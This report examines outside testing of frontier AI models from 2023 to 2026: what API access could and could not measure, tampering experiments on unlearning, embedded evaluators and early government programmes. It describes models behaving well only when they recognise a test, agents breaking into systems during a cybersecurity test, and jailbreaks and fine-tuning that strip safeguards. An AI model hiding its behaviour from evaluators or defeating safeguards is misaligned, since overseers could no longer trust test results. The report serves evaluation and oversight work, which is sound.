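A model may have capabilities that nobody has discovered. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking a model to reason step by step greatly improved its results. Anyone who tested GPT-3 before then would have underestimated it.

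A model with situational awareness could behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of real opportunities. If it behaves the same way in tests, it has only about a 0.2% chance of passing all of 300 independent trials. But if it recognises 90% of the trials and behaves well in those, its failure rate in testing falls to 0.2%, and its chance of passing them all rises to about 55%. More trials of the same kind would help only a little, because the model would recognise most of them as well.

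ARC probably had little trouble in 2023 with models recognising that they were being tested. Its agents understood their own situation so poorly that some accidentally shut down their own program. More capable models could be better at noticing the false names, simulated websites and convenient passwords that test designers use. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in obviously artificial tests with its behaviour in realistic ones, and a large difference would be a warning that the model can tell them apart. Shevlane and colleagues also recommended studying a model's internal activity, which requires white-box access.

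Testing can also create risks. A published set of questions about weapons could help someone train a more dangerous model, and a published technique for bringing out hidden capabilities could help criminals. Developers could also train a model to pass known tests. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars passed official tests but polluted more on the road. They suggested evaluators keep some tests private.

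They also warned of overtrust, in which people release a dangerous model because it got a good result. Someone could have misused ARC's conclusion about GPT-4 in this way by quoting it as proof that the model was safe, although ARC had studied only one kind of danger, in a version that the public never used.

### Did extreme risks distract from present harms?

Money a government spends on rare catastrophes cannot pay for work on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions and false medical advice. In 2023, the evidence for these existing harms was also much stronger. HELM had measured bias and errors in 30 models, whereas the best-known study of biological misuse was a one-hour class.

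Other policy proposals of the time put less emphasis on extreme risks. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023) called for AI developers and deployers to show that their products are safe and effective throughout their use. The group addressed both specialised and general-purpose systems, and it treated accountability as a social and technical matter.

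Shevlane and colleagues proposed adding tests for extreme risks to existing tests. They left out harm from incompetent models because existing tests of accuracy and robustness were the most relevant to it. Very few evaluations covered extreme risks, so a modest investment could have filled a large gap. The two kinds of testing also overlap. For example, a test of whether a model can deceive a stranger is relevant both to fraud such as phishing, which was already widespread, and to larger dangers.

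This reply answers the objection to the research better than it answers the objection about budgets. A government with only a few evaluators in June 2023 would have had good reason to start with its own public services and to ask its security agencies to run the specialist tests.

### How the tests had matured by 2026

Tests of self-replication have grown from ARC's 12 tasks to 86 in RepliBench, whose 20 task groups cover skills such as passing identity checks, acquiring computing power, avoiding detection and setting up new agents. TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page lists a top score of 68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks differ, so this score cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's four out of 12 on ARC's test. It is also out of date as a measure of the best models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and the page notes 13 months without an update. A model could also have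 most of these skills and still fail to combine them into a working plan.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, concludes that an alignment check on a model's chat interface does not carry over to an agent that uses the same model with tools. A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry out a series of harmless-looking steps that lead to the same result. A government therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use, and test it again when someone adds a tool.

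ARC Evals is now an independent organisation called METR, and it does more than test models. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In such a review, outsiders examine the company's whole argument that a model is safe, including its tests, instead of relying on a few tasks of their own. The reviewers benefit from the company's deeper knowledge, but they depend on what the company shows them.

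Developers can also monitor what agents do in real use, which could catch a model that behaves well only in tests. This monitoring also needs testing. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

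## What API-only access left unmeasured

In early 2023, an outsider with an API key could send a model thousands of prompts and read its replies. The company that built the model could also read its output probabilities, retrain it, switch off its filters, record its internal activity and search its training data.

Casper and colleagues list the evaluation techniques that each level of access allows. They include a level between grey-box and white-box that they call de facto white-box access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model through the developer's servers but not copy the weights.

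| Technique | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Test sets | Black-box |
| Attacks that people write by hand | Black-box |
| Automated attacks that do not use gradients | Black-box |
| Attacks developed on one model and tried on another | Black-box |
| Attacks that use output probabilities | Grey-box |
| Attacks that use gradients | De facto white-box |
| Attacks that alter the model's internal activity | De facto white-box |
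| Study of the model's internal mechanisms | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | De facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | White-box |
| Checks on training data, methods and source code | Outside-the-box |
| Tests chosen to fill gaps in the developer's own testing | Outside-the-box |

Benchmarks, original tests and most red teaming need only black-box access. How much outsiders lost by not having deeper access depends on what they were trying to find out.

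### No log-probabilities

The main chat models returned text without token probabilities, which made calibration hard to measure. OpenAI reported that RLHF had damaged GPT-4's calibration, but outsiders could not check this with HELM's method, which needs the probability of each answer. They could instead ask every question 20 times and count how often each answer came up, but this cost 20 times as much.

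Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the Brier score as another standard measure that needs probabilities:

B = (1/N) Σ (p(i) − o(i))²

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to its answer to question i, and o(i) is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An answer with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes add a lot to it.

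Probabilities also make an accuracy score more precise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 50. Its expected score is 70%. A tester who takes one reply per question gets a margin of error of about 9 points, partly because the replies are sampled at random. Using the probabilities instead removes that randomness and cuts the margin to about 4 points. Without them, the tester would need about 20 replies per question to get close to that margin. The benefit is smaller when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

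The difference between seeing word probabilities and seeing only text is clearest for rare behaviour. If a model has a 0.1% chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", a tester whose API reports the probability of that word can find this out in one query, while a tester who sees only text would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

### No fine-tuning and no version without safeguards

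Models learn harmful abilities from internet text, and developers use further training to suppress them. As Casper and colleagues point out, a suppressed ability can return when someone fine-tunes the model on a few new examples. A tester who cannot fine-tune a model therefore cannot tell whether the training removed an ability or only suppressed it.

An outsider who attacked GPT-3.5 with prompts in spring 2023 could have found individual jailbreaks, but could not have learned how easily fine-tuning would undo its safety training. OpenAI opened the model to fine-tuning later that year. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

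Testers can mistake a model's refusal to answer for inability. Suppose a chatbot gets 45 of 100 chemistry questions right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 40. It may be able to answer anywhere from 45% to 85% of them. Reporting the refusals separately shows this uncertainty but does not reduce it. The range is likely to be widest on dangerous topics, where the model refuses most often. When a reply is vague, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model is avoiding the question or lacks the knowledge. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by lending testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

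Bucknall and colleagues add that comparing versions of a model with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards achieve, which a tester who has only the finished product cannot measure.

### No separation of the model from its filters

A commercial chatbot may combine a model with separate programs that screen prompts and replies. Through an API, a tester sees only what the whole system does. Two chatbots can look equally safe from outside and be very different underneath:

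| Out of 1,000 harmful requests | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the filter | 900 | 990 |
| Refused by the model | 90 | 0 |
| Answered | 10 | 10 |
| Answered if someone gets around the filter | 100 | 1,000 |

The last row assumes that A's model refuses 90% of all harmful requests, including those the filter would have caught. A black-box test would give both products a failure rate of 1%, but B depends entirely on its filter. If B's weights leaked, as LLaMA's did, anyone who obtained them would have a model that refuses nothing.

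Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. The testers needed this to find out where a safeguard was failing.

### No gradients or internal activity

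Testers cannot try every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, which Che and colleagues note is far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Gradients make the search more efficient, because a program can start with the changes most likely to push the model towards a chosen reply. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think a person or a black-box search would be highly unlikely to find them.

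Access to a model's internal activity could also help show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative in some conversations and a liberal in others, then compare the answers. Finding no difference shows only that these prompts did not produce one. A tester with internal access could train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activity. If no classifier could do this, the model would have little basis for adjusting its answers. This evidence would still be imperfect, because a better classifier might succeed, and a successful prediction would not prove that the model used the information.

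Asking the model to explain its answer is no substitute for examining its internals. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

Few of these internal methods were ready for use in 2023. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that no existing interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, could support confident claims about safety. Another said that none of the techniques were mature enough for the largest models. Withholding internal activity therefore limited research more than it limited testing. Withholding gradients had a more immediate effect, because researchers already had working attacks that used them.

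### No training data or methods

An outsider who can query a model but not inspect its training data may misjudge what the model has learned. In 2023, researchers publicised a unicorn that GPT-4 had drawn in TikZ, a tool that makes pictures from typed commands. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many like it, and a public forum has a collection of animals drawn in TikZ. Only someone with access to the data could check whether GPT-4 had worked out how to draw the unicorn or adapted an existing picture.

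Missing information about training caused similar errors. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to RLHF, assuming the model had gone through it. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the model had not, so the explanation no longer held. In another study, researchers could not compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because they did not know whether the two had started from the same base model.

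Training records can also expose a bad decision. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, the company gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Its own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Users could see angry posts in their feeds but not the formula that favoured them, and the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

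Cen and Alur also caution against relying on such records alone. Models trained on the same data or with the same procedure can behave very differently, so an auditor who has read all the documentation still has to test the model.

### No test before release

A commercial API opens when the company releases the model, so customers' tests come too late to inform the release decision. Charnock and colleagues add that a product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that limits on requests may prevent testers from collecting enough replies for a reliable result. In March 2023, the waiting list for GPT-4's API delayed automated tests further.

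ARC and the experts OpenAI chose had earlier access, but only by invitation. Governments later negotiated their own access. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in August 2024 both companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

### The case that black-box access was enough

Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling, which means sending prompts by program and reading the replies, was sufficient for many evaluations of the time. They based this partly on the 66 papers described earlier, which they sorted by subject and by how the researchers had reached their models:

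| Research area | Internal access | API | Open models | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluation papers. The evaluation papers rarely used more than sampling and families of related models, even though researchers with internal access wrote a third of them. This suggests that most evaluators at the time would have made little use of deeper access.

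Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 AI researchers. One saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in studying inputs and outputs alone. Others warned that a rigorous experiment needs so many model responses that an academic group might be unable to afford the API fees.

The count of papers is biased because outsiders could not do any study that needed GPT-4's gradients. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access often determined which projects they pursued. One interviewee thought evaluations with deeper access might become important as systems grew more capable, and Bucknall and Trager added that behavioural tests might not be enough for models that use tools. Sampling was enough for the evaluations people were doing, but it may not have been enough for those a government needed.

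Cen and Alur make a more general case for black-box access. They compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model and the trained model. Only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, so they argue that every auditor should at least be able to query it. Queries do not reveal trade secrets the way source code would. The same test works on models with different designs, and auditors can try situations that have not yet occurred.

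They also think this kind of test works better on AI than on people. To test a company's recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather them and ask them to judge sample applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences. A hiring program can process thousands of applications cheaply. New York City requires independent bias audits of such programs. These audits compare how often a program selects people of different races and sexes, which an auditor can calculate from its outputs.

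Black-box results are not guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, though Cen and Alur say they are. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer could supply one version for testing and sell another, and a capable model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

On the main question, the two sides are closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum but say it is not always sufficient, because it doesn't show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, but want deeper access when the stakes justify closer scrutiny. Companies have an interest in providing only the minimum. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance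 than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

A tester with only API access can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by finding one prompt that elicits it. Proving that the model lacks the capability takes far more evidence, and the missing access hindered this work most.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Outsiders could get around some of these limits by studying an open-weight model and applying what they learned to a closed one. This worked surprisingly well for attacks. Researchers used the gradients of open models to find strings of characters that broke those models' safeguards, then tried the same strings on closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, this method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. It exposed weaknesses that ordinary prompts would probably have missed.

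A transferred attack that works is good evidence of a weakness, but the tester learns little from one that fails, because the closed model may have a similar weakness that a slightly different string would expose.

Open models were much less useful for studying what the frontier models could do. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, and a researcher cannot study how an ability works in a model that lacks it. Likewise, fine-tuning LLaMA to remove its refusals shows what information about biology it can provide, but GPT-4 may be able to provide more. One company's training data also cannot show what another company used.

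API-only access limited interpretability research less at the time. Much of that work used tiny models, some with only one layer, because the methods did not yet work on large ones.

*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning and similar changes, puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones. An outsider in 2026 can therefore study a much closer substitute for a closed model than in 2023. The smaller gap also makes such tests more urgent, because anyone can remove the safeguards from these capable open models.

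### How much more tampering revealed

Che and colleagues measured what a tester gains by being able to change a model. They used eight "unlearning" methods to train copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to forget biology knowledge that could be misused, producing 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six altered the model's weights or internal activity.

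To measure the result, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The results for five of the methods, using the most successful version of each, were:

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
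| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, since the best prompt attack left the model close to guessing. Tampering with the model recovered 40 of the 44 points it had lost. Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo leading unlearning methods in 16 steps or fewer. Tamper attack resistance was the only method in the table that held up well, but it had badly damaged the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of long answers, compared with 7.8 for the original.

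Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may have taught the models biology instead of uncovering what they already knew. That is unlikely to explain why their scores returned almost to the original after so few training steps. But the concern has some force, because fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text produced a pattern of success closer to that of some prompt attacks than to that of fine-tuning on biology.

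The experiment also matters for closed models whose users can change only the prompt. Fine-tuning attacks usually did better than the best prompt attack on the same model, and the success of the two tended to rise and fall together. A tester could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate how much an undiscovered prompt might extract. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. They found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, so a tester may be able to learn about many attacks by trying a few well-chosen ones.

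These figures come from one small model and one subject, so the gain on a frontier model could be larger or smaller. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet evaluated a closed model with white-box access. Che and colleagues report that Meta's published red teaming of its open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not appear to include tampering, although anyone who downloaded the models could tamper with them.

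### What evaluators can reach in 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that companies that sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define this precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which they match to a standard in the code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
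| AL1 | Queries before release, with versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, details of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Also the methods behind internal tests and the settings of the product | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
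| AL3 | Also gradients, internal activity, more flexible fine-tuning and full access to the filters | Also the contents of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Even AL1 offers far more than a customer's API did in 2023. Its testers still only send prompts and read text, but they can test the model without its filters and tell whether it won't do a task or can't. A company can therefore remove two of the most serious limits of 2023 without exposing weights or probabilities. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the match with the code is their interpretation and that others may read it differently.

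Practice has often fallen short of the lowest level. The British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. A few days is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. More time would have been valuable here because Apollo was concerned that the model's low rates of deception might reflect its awareness of being tested. A drawback of a longer period is that the company may change the model before releasing it.

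Deeper access creates a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit the tests to be run on the real one. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Evaluators also need to protect their questions, because a company could record those sent through its API and use them in training. Bucknall and colleagues report that for this reason the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a semi-private set of questions and withheld their most secret set. A government with classified questions has even more reason to worry about a company recording them.

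In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic pledged to host independent "embedded evaluators" with the same access as employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing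 one chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish.

Keeping evaluators independent is a harder problem. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

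OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, the assessors receive source code, training data and versions of models from different stages of training, and talk with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months inside the company, studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work, which will help readers judge its results.

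Critics say this falls short of the pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that they lack employee-level access.

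The criticism is fair when measured against what Altman promised. Access has still grown a lot since 2023, and selected outsiders can now examine training data and unreleased models that no API customer could reach. But the companies still choose the evaluators and set the terms, and most outsiders must rely on what those evaluators publish.

### What an API could answer in early 2023

| Question | Through an API | Reason |
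|---|---|---|
| How often does this version answer a given kind of question correctly? | Answerable | A tester can ask a large sample of new questions |
| Do its answers change with the wording, or with the race or sex of the person described? | Answerable | A tester can compare closely matched prompts |
| Does a particular jailbreak work on the product? | Answerable | A tester can try it repeatedly |
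| How well calibrated is the model? | Partly answerable | Repeated questions give only rough and expensive estimates of its probabilities |
| What is the most it can do? | Partly answerable | A success proves an ability, but a failure may reflect a refusal or a poor prompt |
| Can an attacker defeat its safeguards? | Partly answerable | Testers can find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain |
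| Did it train on the test questions? | Partly answerable | It may reproduce them, but failing to do so proves little |
| What could it do after someone fine-tuned it? | Unanswerable for the main chat models | Customers could not fine-tune them |
| How would it behave without its filters? | Unanswerable | Testers could not switch them off |
| What internal process produced an answer? | Unanswerable | Testers could not see internal activity, and the model's own explanation may be wrong |
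| What did the developer train it on? | Unanswerable | The developers kept the data secret |
| Is an unreleased model safe to release? | Unanswerable | Customers got access only after the decision |

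## What governments could have run by mid-2023, and what they adopted

Suppose a government sets up an evaluation team in January 2023 and wants a report by the end of June. The team has two software engineers, a researcher who knows statistics, and an official who arranges access and permissions. It has no legal power over developers, so it uses their models as an ordinary customer. Ministers want to know how the main models compare, whether they answer the public's questions about government services correctly, and whether they would help someone plan serious harm.

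### A six-month programme for four people

All the costs and staff times in this example are estimates. The larger API fees are based on the 467 million tokens that the HELM study ran through OpenAI's text-davinci-002. That model and its successor, text-davinci-003, cost about 2 cents per thousand tokens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, gpt-3.5-turbo cost a tenth as much as the company's earlier GPT-3.5 models. A 2026 copy of OpenAI's price list lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and the estimates use the same prices for 2023.

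Staff time is harder to estimate, and few figures have been published. An engineer at Anthropic needed a week to implement BBQ, an existing test. Creating BBQ had taken about two person-years, all the time four people have in six months. The team therefore has to rely on HELM for broad comparisons and keep its own test small.

| Month | Work | API and subscription fees | Person-weeks | What the results would show |
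|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Install HELM and repeat a tenth of its tests on text-davinci-002 | $900 | 14 | Whether the team can reproduce the published scores |
| February | Run HELM on text-davinci-003; write 300 questions about public services | $9,300 | 18 | How this model compares with the 30 in the HELM study |
| March | Run most of HELM on gpt-3.5-turbo; apply for access to GPT-4 and Claude | $900 | 18 | How ChatGPT's model compares with its predecessors |
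| April | Put the 300 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo; have specialists question GPT-4 and Claude | $200 | 18 | How often one version answers correctly; examples of dangerous help |
| May | Put the 300 questions and a shortened HELM to GPT-4, if OpenAI grants API access | $4,700 | 18 | The same comparisons for the strongest public model |
| June | Repeat the 300 questions on updated versions; write the report | $100 | 18 | Whether the answers have changed since spring |

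In January, the team checks that the software works correctly. HELM's published results include every prompt and reply, so if the team gets different scores, its engineers can trace the difference to particular questions. Without this check, an installation error could distort every later comparison.

In February, the engineers run the whole suite on text-davinci-003, which returns log-probabilities, so they can also measure calibration. Using only one of HELM's three sets of solved examples would cut the fee to about $3,100, but the team would not know how much its choice of examples affected the scores. Meanwhile, the researcher and officials from the relevant departments write the 300 questions and agree on the answers.

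The second HELM run, on gpt-3.5-turbo in March, is cheaper but less complete. The new API returns no log-probabilities, so the team has to leave out the calibration measurements and tests such as HellaSwag that need them.

In the same month, the team joins the waiting list for GPT-4's API. OpenAI gave priority to people who contributed to Evals, so the team could submit some questions it did not mind exposing and keep its 300 private.

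In April, the team asks gpt-3.5-turbo each of the 300 questions ten times, for about $3. Having two people mark all 3,000 replies would take 100 hours, so they mark two replies per question and use a program to look for inconsistencies in the rest. If the model gets 85% of the questions right, the margin of error is about 4 points. The team could report that score for the version it tested, but not for chatbots in general.

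With the companies' written permission, which the official gets beforehand, ten government specialists in weapons and cybersecurity then spend a week each questioning GPT-4 and Claude. They compare the answers with what they can find through a search engine. Their ten person-weeks are in addition to the team's own time. Most of the April fee is for ten ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. The specialists can report any dangerous help they receive, but they cannot conclude from a refusal that a model lacks the knowledge.

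The May work depends on OpenAI's approval. Running all of HELM on GPT-4 would cost at least $14,000, so the team uses one set of solved examples. Without approval, someone can still type the 300 questions into the chat page, which takes about five hours at a minute each, plus any delay from the message cap. HELM would be impossible to run that way because the original study used about 580,000 queries per model on average, which would take one person more than a year of typing day and night.

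At an assumed $3,000 per person-week, the team's time costs $312,000 and the specialists' time $30,000. The API and subscription fees come to about $16,000, less than 5% of the total. A government could easily have afforded this programme, but it would have needed people able to do the work.

Legal powers would have changed the team's timetable more than its budget. With a right to access, the team could have started automated tests of GPT-4 in March, or earlier if the right covered unreleased models. It could also have asked for a version without safeguards to learn more about the model's dangerous knowledge. Computing costs would have mattered only if the team had run open-weight models itself. Evaluating BLOOM took 4,200 GPU hours in the HELM study, or about $8,400 at an assumed $2 per hour, but those results were already public.

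The programme leaves out a controlled trial of whether a chatbot helps novices. The trial described earlier needed about 156 participants. Paying them $200 each for a day would cost around $31,000, roughly twice the team's fees. The larger obstacle is designing a harmless but comparable task and finding experts to grade the results. The programme also leaves out agent tests like ARC's, which needed custom software and constant supervision. A second team might have managed one of these projects by June.

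### American guidance and the question of access

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, published testing guidance in its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is voluntary, applies to all kinds of AI systems, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

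Under "measure", NIST advises organisations to test a system before deployment and regularly while it is in use. It also advises them to report how uncertain their measurements are, compare performance with benchmarks and document the results. It recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. NIST leaves the choice of tests and the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. The team in the example could have taken its reporting rules from the framework, but would have needed HELM or its own questions to test GPT-4.

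In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how audits and assessments could make AI developers accountable. The reply that addressed the practical problems most directly was *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, by Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation in Oxford.

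Thornton and colleagues told NTIA on 12 June that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models, and that no established criteria existed for judging the results. An API was enough for some audits after release, but auditors also needed access before release, and some techniques required more than an API could provide.

They proposed combining three kinds of evaluation. Auditors would use benchmarks where good ones existed, and the response named HELM as one of the few. Where no benchmark existed, auditors would try to bring out harmful behaviour, as ARC had done. The third kind was exploratory research to find problems that nobody had yet defined. To discourage superficial audits, they suggested having several independent auditors examine the same company and comparing their findings. That would be a good test of the auditors, but it would multiply the demand for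 experts whom the response described as scarce.

One proposed solution to the access problem was a "research API" with several levels. It would let trusted auditors fine-tune a model, examine its training data and compare versions, while an external review board helped limit the risk of leaks. A company or a third party could run the service. This would have removed several of the limits on outsiders in early 2023 without giving them a copy of the weights.

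NTIA published its finding on access on 27 March 2024, more than nine months later. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the agency accepted that outsiders could do some evaluations without a developer's help, but concluded that they would sometimes need documentation, data, code and models, and might also need the surrounding software and information about how the company makes decisions. Respondents to the consultation had named lack of access as one of the main barriers to accountability.

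ARC had argued that auditors should have particularly deep access, and the resources to simulate the theft of a model's weights. Criminals who stole the weights could modify the model freely, so an auditor restricted to the public product would underestimate what they could do. This argument is strong for models whose theft could cause severe harm, but weaker for a routine check of whether a chatbot gives correct advice about benefits.

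NTIA thought government had a role in helping suitable evaluators get access while protecting privacy and intellectual property. It did not settle how much access each kind of evaluation required. The finding supported the case for deeper testing, but it came too late to help anyone testing models in 2023 and did not give evaluators a right of access.

### Britain's taskforce turns to evaluation

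On 24 April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which would eventually test models itself. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement for public services, so that Britain would have its own capability and adopt the technology widely. It promised work on safety and reliability but did not mention testing companies' models.

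The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus before an international summit that autumn. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, partly to help it build better evaluations.

In September, the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. In its first progress report, published on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party should develop technical evaluations, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". It gave cyberattacks and biological threats as examples of risks that could grow as models improved.

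Hogarth also said that when he arrived in June, the responsible department employed only one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join in April. If he had only tested models until the end of June, he would have had about 13 weeks at most, compared with 104 person-weeks in the example. He could perhaps have run HELM on gpt-3.5-turbo and written a small test in that time, but he also advised on the government's wider AI safety plans.

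The example would have cost about 0.3% of the Taskforce's initial £100 million, so money does not explain why there was no early testing programme. The shortage of staff explains much of it. In its second progress report, dated 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. It could not match AI companies' pay, and the companies' prestige and the chance to learn there also attracted researchers. Hogarth (2023) puts the research team's combined experience of frontier AI at 150 years, up from three in June. This figure adds together everyone's years in the field, so it shows that the team had grown, but not whether its members had run good evaluations before.

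### What the Taskforce bought in and what it left out

The Taskforce made up for its small staff by working with outside organisations. The September report named six, and a government notice in October added three (reprinted in Dean, 2023, *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*). Two more joined by the end of that month.

| Organisation | Work for the Taskforce | Kind of evaluation or support |
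|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, with Redwood Research and RAND | Risks just beyond the current frontier | Dangerous capabilities |
| Trail of Bits | Frontier AI and cybersecurity | Dangerous capabilities |
| Gryphon Scientific | Models as a tool for rapid progress in the life sciences | Dangerous capabilities |
| Faculty | How much models could help a novice with harmful aims | Comparison of what people can do with and without a model |
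| Advai | Weaknesses in frontier systems | Attacks on models and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | Loss of human control | Deception and other alignment failures |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of social effects | Behaviour and effects on society |
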